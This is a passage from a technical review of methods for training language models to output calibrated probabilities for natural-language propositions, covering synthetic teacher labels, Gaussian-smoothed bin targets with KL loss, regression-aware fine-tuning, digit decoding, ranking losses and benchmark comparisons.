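Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to comparisons between unrelated passages. The final formula did not cause it, since Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the items. To decide whether a couple on a beach is more likely to be holding hands than a woman at a loom is to be a seamstress, a model has to estimate both probabilities anyway, so the comparison saves no work. It also loses information, because the answer records only which estimate was larger. In a separate test, GPT-4o was more accurate when the human labels of the two items were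 further apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparisons may still work better within a group of related items.

Even a perfect ranking would not have supplied the probabilities themselves, so someone would still have had to label some of the items directly.

### Averaging five answers from one model

In *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) extended the task to audio and video contexts. They used UNLI's human labels for text but had no graded labels for training on audio or video. Their method, CLUE, has one teacher model reason about each item five separate times and uses the average of its answers as the label.

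To choose a teacher, they compared candidates with four expert annotators on a small set of video claims. The set apparently had 105 claims, since every accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/105. One answer from the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had an accuracy of 66% and a mean squared error of 0.0367. They report that averaging five answers gave an accuracy of 86% and a squared error of 0.0000156, more than 2,000 times smaller.

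The appendix repeats the same figures, so this is not a copying slip in the main text. But the drop can't be real if the figures measure the average error per item. If the answers have a systematic error $b$ and independent random errors with variance $s^2$, the expected squared error of an average of $K$ answers is

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{K}$$

Averaging five answers can therefore reduce the expected error to one fifth at best, here from 0.0367 to about 0.007.

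Other results in the paper also conflict with such a tiny error. An accuracy of 86% means that about one item in seven was wrong. If "wrong" means that the teacher's average and the human rating were on opposite sides of 0.5, the reported error is possible only if the human ratings of those items were typically within about 0.01 of 0.5, but the annotators mostly gave ratings near 0 or 1. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. For a version of Qwen3-Omni that doesn't reason before answering, the appendix lists an error of 0.000068 for the majority of five answers and 0.067 for their average. That is a thousandfold difference in the other direction, although the accuracies were 53% and 57%. Perhaps some of the figures compare averages over the whole set of claims, in which case errors in opposite directions would cancel.

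The appendix gives a more believable figure for the version of Qwen3-VL without reasoning: averaging reduced its squared error from 0.027 to 0.013. Averaging five answers probably does help, but by a factor of about two rather than two thousand.

### What the student inherits

A student can be more accurate, on average, than its teacher's individual answers. Suppose a kind of event happens 1% of the time, and the teacher estimates its probability at 0.02 half the time and 0.08 the other half. A student that sees many such events will learn to answer about 0.05, the average label. Averaging removes the teacher's random errors but not its tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events. More labels from the same teacher would only make the student repeat that mistake more consistently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their synthetic labels limits how good the student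 can become.

Asking several models instead of one helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Three of Wang and colleagues' four teachers belong to the Qwen family, as do two of the three student models. If the Qwen models share a bias, such as avoiding the middle of the scale, their estimates will be close together, and the fourth teacher's estimate may well be close to them too. The program then accepts the labels without consulting the judge. Low discrepancy is therefore good evidence that the teachers' random errors are small, but much weaker evidence that their estimates are right.

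Wang and colleagues kept UNLI's human labels in the training data and repeated them up to four times to give them more weight. This probably helps most with everyday scenes like those in UNLI. For longer and harder contexts, the student's only graded labels come from its teachers. The synthetic labels still improved the student's results on most tests.

The balance of true and false propositions in the training data also affects the student's estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' video dataset, claims unsupported by the video outnumbered supported ones by 6.5 to 1. When they trained on all the claims, the student's estimates shifted toward 0, and its squared error against human ratings on claims about video with sound was 0.103, compared with 0.079 when they trained on equal numbers of both kinds. A developer who chooses propositions mainly because they are easy to label may therefore change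 the student's probabilities even if every label is correct.

A test that uses labels from the same teachers, or from similar models, can't reveal these inherited errors. If teacher and student both give 0.05 to events that happen 1% of the time, the student gets a perfect score. Some of Wang and colleagues' tests use model-written labels, so good results there mainly show that the student has learned to agree with language models.

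## Training a model to predict a distribution over probability bins

Wang and colleagues train a model to answer with a single token that stands for a range of probabilities. The training target assigns a probability to each of these tokens, so the model can learn differences in probability smaller than the width of one range. They don't train the model to write out a number because ordinary next-token training ignores numeric distance. If the correct answer were "0.62", writing "0.69" would be no worse than writing "0.63".

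### From a label to a target

The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal bins, $b_0,\dots,b_{N-1}$, and gives each bin $b_j$ a special token $t_j$. A function $f$ assigns each bin a value. The natural choice is the bin's center, so with ten bins the values are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

If the target for 0.62 were simply the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the model would get the same target for 0.68. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each label $y$ with a narrow Gaussian (a bell curve) centered at $y$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and divide it among the bins:

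$$q_j=F(m_{j+1})-F(m_j),\qquad m_j=\tfrac12\big(f(b_{j-1})+f(b_j)\big)$$

Here $F(v)$ is the share of the Gaussian that lies below $v$, and $m_j$ is the midpoint between the values of bin $j$ and the bin below it. The formula assigns each part of the Gaussian to the bin with the nearest value. The first bin also gets everything below 0, and the last bin everything above 1. Jiang and colleagues proved that no other division among the bins is closer to the original Gaussian when closeness is measured by the squared distance that probability has to move.

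With ten bins and $\sigma=0.05$, the targets for 0.62 and 0.68 are as follows.

| Label | Bin 0.45 | Bin 0.55 | Bin 0.65 | Bin 0.75 | Bin 0.85 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.008 | 0.336 | 0.601 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.62 |
| 0.68 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.601 | 0.336 | 0.008 | 0.68 |

Both labels give the same weight to the bin that contains them, but the rest of the weights are mirror images. To get an estimate from the trained model, the program takes the expected value over the bins, which is the expected label score from the section on scoring:

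$$\hat y=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} f(b_j)\,p(t_j\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the context and proposition and $p(t_j\mid x)$ is the model's probability for token $t_j$. If the model reproduces the first row of the table, the estimate is 0.62.

This works only if the Gaussian is wide enough to reach the neighboring bins. When $\sigma$ is half the bin width, as here, the mean of the target stays within about 0.0003 of the label, except near 0 and 1. With ten bins and $\sigma=0.01$, nearly all of the curve for a label of 0.62 falls into one bin, and the target's mean is 0.648. Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 100 bins with $\sigma$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so a few of their combinations lose much of the detail the Gaussian is meant to preserve.

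The Gaussian has width so that the model can learn which bins are close together. Without it, the bin tokens would be unrelated symbols whose order the model could learn only indirectly. The width does not represent doubt about whether the proposition is true, which the 0.62 already captures.

### The training loss

Training minimizes the forward KL divergence from the target distribution $Q$ to the model's distribution $P$, averaged over the examples:

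$$\mathcal L_{\text{Direct}}=\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its derivative with respect to the logit of bin $j$ is $p_j-q_j$, so each step raises the logits of bins that have too little probability and lowers the logits of bins that have too much. Because the answer is a single token, the program can compute the loss exactly, without sampling answers.

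Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a bin where the target has substantial probability. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, mainly penalizes a model for giving probability to bins where the target has little. Wang and colleagues chose forward KL because their training was more stable with it.

If similar propositions come with different labels, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of their target distributions. For example, if half the labels are 0.3 and half are 0.9, the model should learn a distribution with two peaks and a mean of 0.6. Training on squared error would also give 0.6, but the two peaks show that the labels differed. Wang and colleagues get the same effect within a single example by mixing several teachers' estimates. The peaks may reflect human disagreement, but they could also appear because the model can't distinguish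 two kinds of proposition.

### Probabilities near 0 and 1

If each bin is represented by its center, the estimate is an average of those centers, so it can't be lower than the lowest center or higher than the highest. That limits it to between 0.05 and 0.95 with ten bins, and between 0.005 and 0.995 with 100.

The Gaussian makes the problem worse. When the label is close to 0, about half the curve lies below 0 and goes into the first bin, while the other half spreads into higher bins, so the mean of the target is too high. The table shows this mean for three labels. A model that learned its targets perfectly would give this mean as its estimate.

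| Bins | $\sigma$ | Label 0.001 | Label 0.01 | Label 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.648 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.620 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.620 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.620 |

The firm that could pay $3,000 to prevent a $1 million failure should pay only if the probability of failure is above 0.003. With any of these settings, it would always pay. Recalibration could in principle map 0.023 back to 0.001 and 0.028 back to 0.01, but an error of half a percentage point in the model's output would be enough to confuse the two.

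Wang and colleagues partly avoid this by inverting the logistic function that UNLI used to turn slider positions into probabilities, so that their model is more sensitive to differences near 0 and 1. Bins of equal width on the slider scale cover very narrow ranges of probability near 0 and 1. If the function is as steep as UNLI's smallest label implies, the center of the lowest of 100 bins corresponds to a probability below 0.0000004.

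Using the slider scale for the bins also has drawbacks. It relies on UNLI's smallest labels, which are hard to take literally. Averaging slider positions also differs from averaging probabilities. If a model gives equal weight to 0.01 and 0.5, the average is 0.255 on the probability scale, but about 0.09 if the slider positions are averaged and the result is converted back to a probability. And since the teacher models write ordinary probabilities, their labels must be converted to slider positions, or the same bin would represent different probabilities for human and synthetic labels.

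### Learning from pairs

Some datasets record only which of two propositions is more probable. For these, Wang and colleagues use a margin loss on the two estimates:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Rank}}=\mathbb E\big[\max\{0,\;\delta-\operatorname{sgn}(y_1-y_2)\,(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)\}\big]$$

The sign function is 1 if the first proposition is more probable and −1 if the second is. The loss is zero when the estimates are in the right order and at least $\delta$ apart. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.1 and the first proposition is more probable, estimates of 0.70 and 0.50 give a loss of 0, estimates of 0.55 and 0.50 give a loss of 0.05, and estimates of 0.50 and 0.55 give a loss of 0.15.

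The pairs come from two datasets. In δ-NLI, an extra sentence makes a proposition more or less likely. In HellaSwag, one of several endings to a short passage is the most plausible. The two members of a pair therefore share most of their text, unlike the unrelated passages that the teacher models handled poorly.

The margin loss says nothing about the level of the estimates, since adding 0.2 to both changes nothing. It also demands the same gap for every pair. If the extra sentence raises the true probability from 0.50 to 0.52, a model that gets both numbers exactly right still has a loss of 0.08, and can reduce it only by exaggerating the difference. Numeric labels have to hold the scale in place, so the full training loss combines both kinds:

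$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{Direct}}(\text{human})+\beta_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{Direct}}(\text{synthetic})+\beta_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{Rank}}(\text{pairs})$$

Wang and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 for $\beta_2$. They trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged.

### Why not train the expected value directly?

Since the program only uses the expected value, it might seem simpler to minimize its squared error, $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$. The trouble shows up in the gradient. Raising the logit of bin $i$ raises $p_i$ and lowers every other probability, and the chain rule gives

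$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2=(\hat y-y)\;p_i\,\big(f(b_i)-\hat y\big)$$

(The appendix by Wang and colleagues has the label instead of $\hat y$ in the last factor, which seems to be a slip, but their argument works either way.) If the estimate is too low, training raises the logits of all the bins above it. Among those with equal probability, it raises the one farthest from the estimate the most.

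In this example, a model starts with a probability of 0.1 for each of ten bins, so its estimate is 0.5, and the label is 0.62. The table shows the direction and relative size of the first step for some of the logits.

| Bin | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0054 | −0.100 |
| 0.45 | −0.0006 | −0.092 |
| 0.55 | +0.0006 | +0.236 |
| 0.65 | +0.0018 | +0.501 |
| 0.75 | +0.0030 | −0.045 |
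| 0.95 | +0.0054 | −0.100 |

Squared error pushes the bin at 0.95 up three times as hard as the bin at 0.65, which contains the label, whereas KL divergence pushes the bin at 0.95 down.

Squared error also doesn't determine a unique distribution. If the label is 0.62, a model that gives 0.633 to the bin at 0.95 and 0.367 to the bin at 0.05 has an expected value of 0.62 and a squared error of zero, although both bins are far from the label. The margin loss has the same problem because its gradient contains the same factor, $p_i(f(b_i)-\hat y)$. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither loss alone guarantees that the most likely bin is a reasonable estimate, so they train on KL divergence wherever they have numeric labels.

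How much this matters depends on how the distribution is turned into a single estimate. A program that always takes the expected value gets 0.62 either way, but someone using a hosted service that returns only the most likely token would get 0.95.

A second problem, which affects every readout, is that the gradient of the squared error nearly vanishes when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the label is 0.05 and the model gives 0.999 to the bin at 0.95 and 0.001 to the bin at 0.05. The gradient for the bin at 0.95 is about 0.0008 under squared error and 0.999 under KL divergence.

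KL divergence has the opposite weakness of ignoring the distance between bins. If the label is 0.02, moving 2% of the model's probability from the lowest bin to the bin at 0.25 raises the estimate by 0.004, while moving it to the bin at 0.95 raises the estimate by 0.018. Both mistakes increase the KL divergence by almost the same amount. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, showing that a distribution with a small KL divergence from the truth can still have a badly wrong mean. For probabilities, the error in the mean is limited because no two bins are more than 1 apart.

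The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes distance into account and also penalizes a distribution that is spread over distant bins, even if its mean is right. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), which uses it to reward sampled numbers, writes it as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb E\,|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the model's distribution. For a label of 0.62, the distribution split between 0.05 and 0.95 scores 0.21, and one with everything in the bin at 0.65 scores 0.03, where lower is better. Squared error on the mean prefers the split. CRPS doesn't cure the vanishing gradient, though. For the confidently wrong model above, its gradient for the upper bin is only about 0.0018.

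### Squared error on digits the model already knows

Lukasik and colleagues nevertheless get good results by training on squared error. Their method, regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), uses digit tokens already in the model's vocabulary, such as "1" to "5" for star ratings. It computes the expected value over those tokens and minimizes the squared difference between that value and the label. They consider it an advantage that any distribution with the right expected value minimizes this loss. Any rating between 1 and 5 is a weighted average of 1 and 5, so the five tokens are enough to express a rating such as 3.7.

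They trained Gemma-2 models on 10,000 reviews of personal care products and measured the root mean squared error of the predicted star ratings.

| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training, written answer | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Next-token training, expected value | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Separate output layer, squared error | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RAFT | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on numeric error, and RAFT's smaller advantage over a separate output layer seems to come from pretraining. Lukasik and colleagues trained the 2B model on reviews of wireless products, starting from either pretrained or random weights. From pretrained weights, RAFT had an error of 0.47 and the output layer had an error of 0.51. From random weights, the errors were 1.85 and 0.94. Pretraining gives a token like "4" some numeric meaning, so RAFT starts from a sensible estimate,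 whereas special bin tokens must get their meaning from the fine-tuning data. Using the existing tokens "0" to "9" for ten bins might help, but the bins would be coarser.

Later work extends RAFT to models that reason before giving a score. *TRACT* (2025) combines it with written reasoning for models that grade text, and *REAL* (2026) gives the loss for this setting as

$$(\hat y-y)^2-\lambda\log p(\text{reasoning},\,y\mid x)$$

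The second term is the ordinary next-token loss on the reasoning and the correct score. It also greatly constrains the distribution, because a model that puts all its probability on 1 and 5 when the correct score is 3 now has a large loss.

### Writing the number digit by digit

A model can also express fine distinctions by writing several digits. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) describes this as repeatedly dividing bins. The first digit after the decimal point chooses one of ten bins, the second chooses one of ten smaller bins within it, and so on. Three digits can distinguish 1,000 values with only ten different tokens, whereas giving each bin its own token would require 1,000 tokens.

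More bins are not always better. For a model that writes $k$ binary digits and learns a smooth density $g$ from $n$ examples, Song and Bahri show that the expected squared error of the learned density is approximately

$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 g'(v)^2\,dv+\frac{2^k}{n}$$

The first term is the error from coarse bins, which shrinks as $k$ grows. The second is noise from having few examples per bin, which doubles with each digit. In the experiment with 16,384 examples, about five binary digits (32 bins) worked best. With only 1,024 examples and many digits, the digit model did better than the formula predicts, perhaps because it tends to learn smooth distributions.

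Song and Bahri also compared digits with single-token bins on real datasets. On all eleven that they list in the main text, the bins had a worse log score, for example 1.33 against 0.34 on airfoil noise. This result may not carry over to the method of Wang and colleagues, because Song and Bahri trained small networks on tables of numbers, without using a Gaussian to indicate which bins were neighbors. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025), by contrast, describes bins as more robust than a single numeric output in many applications.

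Training a model to write the probability as digits again fails to account for the distance between the answer and the label. If the label is 0.30, an answer of 0.29 has both decimals wrong, while 0.39 has one right, even though 0.29 is closer. But digits can represent very small probabilities. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) writes each number with a sign, an exponent and a few digits, so that 72.5 becomes 725 × 10⁻¹. In that notation, 0.01 and 0.001 have different exponents, so they aren't grouped together in a lowest bin.

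Another advantage is that digits can represent a rounded label as a range. A rater who says 70% may mean anything from 65% to 75%, but ordinary training would teach the model to say exactly 0.700. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, minimize the negative logarithm of the total probability of all numbers in the range. For three-digit numbers from 0.650 to 0.749, that total is

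$$p(6)\,p(\text{next}\ge 5\mid 6)+p(7)\,p(\text{next}\le 4\mid 7)$$

The third digit can be ignored because any value is acceptable. In general, the program needs the model's digit probabilities only along the two ends of the range, however many numbers lie between them. The same shortcut makes training on CRPS practical. Yan and colleagues tested their method on molecular measurements and the running times of programs. It would also suit probability labels, because many of them are round numbers.

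### Reading the number from internal states

A small extra network can learn to turn the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each token it reads, into an estimate, so the model doesn't have to express the estimate in tokens. This makes squared error easy to use and needs only one pass through the model. Wang and colleagues decided against this approach partly because earlier work had found no clear benefit from larger models. Tang et al. (2025), in *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression*, likewise report that neither model size nor language understanding always improves the results. Wang and colleagues also wanted users to be able to get estimates from ordinary language model services, which return tokens.

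The design of the extra network matters a lot. In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) compared several designs on six datasets of human ratings and similar scores, using four language models. The correlation between predictions and labels averaged 0.444 for a single linear layer and 0.563 for a two-layer network, compared with 0.550 for asking the language model without further training. RAFT reached 0.661. Their own network, which goes over the representations of all the tokens several times before giving a number, reached 0.729 while leaving the language model unchanged. RAFT did better than their network when there were fewer than 256 training examples.

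Those results are hard to reconcile with those of Lukasik and colleagues, whose output layers came within a few hundredths of RAFT. The two teams used different models, datasets and ways of combining the representations. A poor result for "regression from internal states" may therefore reflect the particular implementation more than the approach.

### Comparisons on probability labels

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison for probabilities by training two versions of a 3B model on text, sound and video. One predicts a distribution over 100 bins, using Gaussian targets with $\sigma=0.05$, and the other writes the probability as text. The table shows each version's mean squared error against human ratings.

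| Context | Distribution over bins | Number as text |
|---|---|---|
| Text (UNLI) | 0.057 | 0.081 |
| Video, judged by the picture | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| Video, judged by the sound | 0.084 | 0.034 |
| Video, judged by both | 0.079 | 0.098 |

Bins did better than written numbers in three of the four settings, but much worse on sound. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to smoother estimates, which doesn't explain the result on sound. That gap is also far too large to come from bins being unable to represent exactly 0 or 1, as written numbers can. With these settings, a label of 0 has a target with a mean of about 0.023, which adds only 0.0005 to the squared error.

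Zhang and colleagues also replaced the KL loss with direct regression on a single number, keeping the model, training data and LoRA settings the same. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 49.8%, about chance, on yes-or-no questions about sound recordings, and by 12 to 29 points on claims about videos. They conclude that their gains come from training on a distribution. That is probably true of their setup, but a fall to chance looks more like failed training than the best regression can do. Lukasik and colleagues got good results with output layers trained on squared error, and settings that suit one loss can be wrong for another.

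Their tests of other bin settings are also puzzling. For claims judged by both picture and sound, accuracy was 70.1% with 100 bins and $\sigma=0.05$. It fell to 56.4% with 10 bins, 56.6% with 200 bins, 56.8% with $\sigma=0.1$ and 59.3% with $\sigma=0.01$. A yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the estimate is above 0.5, so halving the width of bins that are already 0.01 wide should hardly matter. The pattern could come from chance differences between training runs or from choosing the settings by their test results. On the sound recordings, all five settings scored between 94.6% and 95.8%, which suggests that the exact number of bins and the width of the Gaussian have little effect on yes-or-no accuracy. They do matter a lot for small probabilities, as the targets for 0.001 and 0.01 show.

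## What larger models, synthetic labels and ranking each added

Wang and colleagues first trained larger base models on UNLI's human labels alone, then added the labels from the four teacher models, and finally added the margin loss on pairs. They tested the model after each step, so readers can estimate how much each addition helped.

Their suite has fourteen tests of three types. Five compare the model's estimates with labels. UNLI and Circa, the dataset of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, have human labels, while the labels for the other three come from language models. GNLI covers distant kinds of text, such as fan forums and medical writing. For EntailmentBank (science explanations) and e-CARE (causes and effects), a language model rewrote existing items, following a prompt to write contexts that would make the proposition "highly likely" (about 0.9), "moderately likely" (0.7),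 "neutral" (0.5), "unlikely" (0.3) or contradicted (0.1).

In four tests, the task is to identify the most plausible of several alternatives. In δ-SNLI and δ-ATOMIC, an added sentence makes a proposition more or less likely. COPA offers two possible causes or effects of an event, and HellaSwag offers several endings to a passage. The model has to estimate each alternative's probability without seeing the others, which is much harder than multiple choice. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference using pairs of facts that support the same conclusion. The task was to decide which fact supports the conclusion better, or whether they support it equally. When GPT-4 estimated a probability for each fact separately, its F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.289, worse than the 0.333 expected from guessing. When it saw both facts at once, it scored 0.540.

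The last five tests use the model's probabilities inside two larger reasoning systems, BIRD and Maieutic Prompting.

### How BIRD combines probabilities

One of the examples in *BIRD* is whether to build a charging station at a particular site. A language model first lists factors that matter for such decisions in general, with the possible values of each. Every value $f_j$ has its own probability $P(O\mid f_j)$ that building is the right choice, given that value alone. BIRD combines the values of $N$ factors as follows:

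$$P(O\mid f_1,\dots,f_N)\approx\frac{\prod_j P(O\mid f_j)}{\prod_j P(O\mid f_j)+\prod_j\big(1-P(O\mid f_j)\big)}$$

Suppose the site is on a busy highway and has no other station nearby, and each of these facts alone gives a probability of 0.75. Together they give 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.90. If the description doesn't mention parking, BIRD weights the possibilities equally and averages the results. If ample parking alone gives 0.75 and little parking alone gives 0.25, the combined probabilities are 0.96 and 0.75, and the estimate is their average, 0.86.

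The formula treats the factors as independent evidence. If two factors are the same fact in different words, BIRD counts that fact twice and gets 0.90 where 0.75 would be right.

Feng and colleagues fit the single-factor probabilities to a language model's coarse ratings, such as "likely" or "very unlikely", of 128 random combinations of factor values. Wang and colleagues skip this fitting. Their model directly estimates the probability of each factor value given the context and of each outcome given that value. They then rescale the results for the two outcomes to sum to 1. The test counts how often the correct outcome gets the higher probability.

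### How Maieutic Prompting combines probabilities

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, check a statement by having a language model write explanations of why it would be true and why it would be false, and then explanations of those explanations. For "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", one reason to answer "false" is that Kirk is a character in Star Trek. Each explanation $E$ at the end of a chain gets a belief weight, based on the probability that the model answers "true" to $E$ and to its negation:

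$$w_E=\frac{p(\text{true}\mid E)-p(\text{true}\mid \neg E)}{p(\text{true}\mid E)+p(\text{true}\mid \neg E)}$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.8. The link from each explanation to the statement it supports or undermines also has a weight. A solver then chooses the combination of true and false values that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

Suppose the link from the Star Trek explanation to "false" has a weight of 0.7. A weaker explanation, that Star Wars has starship captains, supports "true" with a belief weight of 0.3 and a link weight of 0.6. If the solver calls the statement false, it can reject the weaker explanation and lose only 0.3. If it calls the statement true, it loses at least 0.7, so it answers "false".

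The belief weight of the Star Trek explanation could fall from 0.8 to 0.4 without changing the answer. Accuracy on these tests therefore measures the underlying probabilities only roughly. Wang and colleagues make a related suggestion, that their gains with Maieutic Prompting were small because the method has no fully probabilistic interpretation.

### The results step by step

The table shows correlations for the first five tests and accuracy in percent for the rest. The last column gives the higher of the scores from GPT-4o and a 32B version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, both of which Wang and colleagues prompted without further training.

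| Test | RoBERTa | Qwen2.5-14B, UNLI only | With synthetic labels | With ranking too | Better untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNLI | 0.707 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.699 |
| Circa | 0.430 | 0.536 | 0.564 | 0.747 | 0.734 |
| GNLI | 0.586 | 0.814 | 0.838 | 0.820 | 0.796 |
| EntailmentBank | 0.503 | 0.735 | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.783 |
| e-CARE | 0.738 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.898 |
| δ-SNLI | 77.9 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 88.9 | 77.2 |
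| δ-ATOMIC | 75.0 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| COPA | 83.0 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 95.7 | 75.4 |
| Com2Sense, Maieutic | 50.6 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| CREAK, Maieutic | 62.5 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| CSQA2, Maieutic | 49.5 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 60.6 |
| Com2Sense, BIRD | 65.0 | 71.3 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 76.8 |
| TODAY, BIRD | 56.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 64.0 |

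None of the fourteen scores measures calibration. The first nine depend only on the order of the estimates, and the last five depend only on which answer gets the highest estimate.

#### Larger base models

The main evidence that larger models help is the rise on UNLI from 0.707 with RoBERTa to 0.813. Two smaller base models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, did nearly as well, at 0.804 and 0.802. But RoBERTa is also an older type of network than these models, and earlier work trained such networks to output a single number instead of a distribution over bins, so some of the gain may come from the new loss.

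The 7B and 14B versions of Qwen provide the cleanest comparison of model size because they were trained with the same labels and loss. The 14B model did better on 11 of the 14 tests. Its correlation on EntailmentBank was 0.735, against 0.687 for the 7B model, and its accuracy on HellaSwag was 75.3%, against 70.2%. It did worse on Com2Sense with BIRD, at 71.3% against 76.3%. Doubling the size added only 0.011 on UNLI, where noise in the labels leaves little room for improvement.

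Training on UNLI alone doesn't seem to carry over well to conversation. On Circa, the 14B model reached 0.536, far below the 0.734 of the better untrained model. The table has no scores for Qwen2.5-14B before training, so it is hard to tell whether training made the model worse at this or it was weak to begin with.

#### Synthetic labels

The teachers' labels made no difference on UNLI, probably because the model already had human labels for many pairs of that kind. They helped more on unfamiliar text, raising the score from 0.735 to 0.789 on EntailmentBank, from 0.536 to 0.564 on Circa and from 0.814 to 0.838 on GNLI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples taught the model to combine several pieces of evidence, because they came from ANLI and WANLI, which have longer contexts and a wider range of inferences.

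Of the two largest gains, the one on Circa is more convincing than the one on EntailmentBank because Circa's labels come from people. A language model labeled EntailmentBank, so a model trained on language models' labels may score higher there partly because it has learned to reproduce their judgments. Scores also rose by one to three points on all three Maieutic tests. These gains are small, but they are useful supporting evidence because the tests have definite true-or-false answers.

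Feng and colleagues found a similar benefit from graded synthetic labels on a smaller scale. They trained two models on extra Com2Sense examples for which BIRD favored the correct answer, labeled with either that answer or BIRD's probabilities. The probabilities raised average accuracy on four tests from 67.9% to 68.9% for one model and from 69.7% to 71.2% for the other.

#### Ranking

Ranking produced the largest gains, including a rise from 75.5% to 95.7% on HellaSwag. But HellaSwag was also one of the two datasets used for ranking training, which rewarded the model for giving the most plausible ending the highest probability, just as the test does. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so the trained model may also have learned to recognize machine-written text. The other ranking dataset, δ-NLI, is the source of δ-SNLI and δ-ATOMIC, where scores rose by 2.9 and 6.4 points.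 The score on COPA, which was not used in the training, rose by only 1.4 points.

Accuracy on Com2Sense with BIRD rose from 73.3% to 89.8%, although Com2Sense wasn't in the training data either. However, its task is close to what δ-NLI teaches, because each item adds a sentence to a scenario and the system must decide which of two outcomes the sentence supports. Accuracy on TODAY, which is about the order of events in time and also uses BIRD, fell from 67.0% to 66.3%. That drop means little, because each of these percentages would have a standard error of about 1.5 points even if the test used all 1,000 items that Feng and colleagues had. But if ranking had made the probabilities better for Bayesian reasoning in general, accuracy on TODAY should have improved too.

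The rise on Circa, from 0.564 to 0.747, is harder to dismiss because neither ranking dataset consists of indirect answers to questions, and the labels come from people. The final score is close to that of the better untrained model, so ranking may have restored an ability that training on short scene descriptions had weakened, though that would still be useful.

Adding ranking lowered the GNLI score from 0.838 to 0.820, so a developer who wants good estimates for varied text and doesn't need to choose between alternatives might reasonably leave ranking out.

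### How large the improvement is

The final model beat the better untrained model on 13 of the 14 tests. The largest margins were mostly on the four tests whose source datasets were also in the training data. On those, it gained 0.113 in correlation on UNLI, and 11.7, 16.9 and 20.3 points of accuracy on δ-SNLI, δ-ATOMIC and HellaSwag. On the other four correlation tests, it gained between 0.004 and 0.024. On the other six accuracy tests, the results ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 13.0, with gains of 6 or 7 points on CREAK and CSQA2. It is still impressive that a 14B model answering with one token matches or beats GPT-4o on most of these tests.

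The untrained models might have done better with another prompt. Wang and colleagues asked the teachers to reason at length about background knowledge, but told the untrained models to write only a number. In the earlier experiment on pairwise comparison, direct estimates from two 32B reasoning models had correlations of 0.687 and 0.741 on UNLI's neutral items alone. Correlations are usually lower on such a narrow set, so the best untrained score on all of UNLI, 0.699, looks low.

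Wang and colleagues describe their model as competitive with, or better than, more complex reasoning systems on some tasks, including Com2Sense with BIRD. Their 89.8% on Com2Sense is between Feng and colleagues' own scores of 89.0% with Llama 2 70B and 92.3% with Llama 3.1 70B. On TODAY, their 66.3% is well below Feng and colleagues' 73.9% and 74.3%. However, Feng and colleagues left out every case that BIRD could not match to any factor, and those may have been the harder ones.

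With GPT-3, Jung and colleagues scored 72.5% on Com2Sense, 85.2% on CREAK and 69.5% on CSQA2, all higher than Wang and colleagues' final model. But they also used a separate inference model to look for contradictions between explanations. Wang and colleagues removed this inference model to make the test harder. Without it, Jung and colleagues' accuracy on Com2Sense fell to 65.6%, below the 71.0% of Wang and colleagues' model. This suggests that the trained probabilities are better than GPT-3's, though a good contradiction checker helps about as much as better probabilities do.

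### Agreement with larger groups of people

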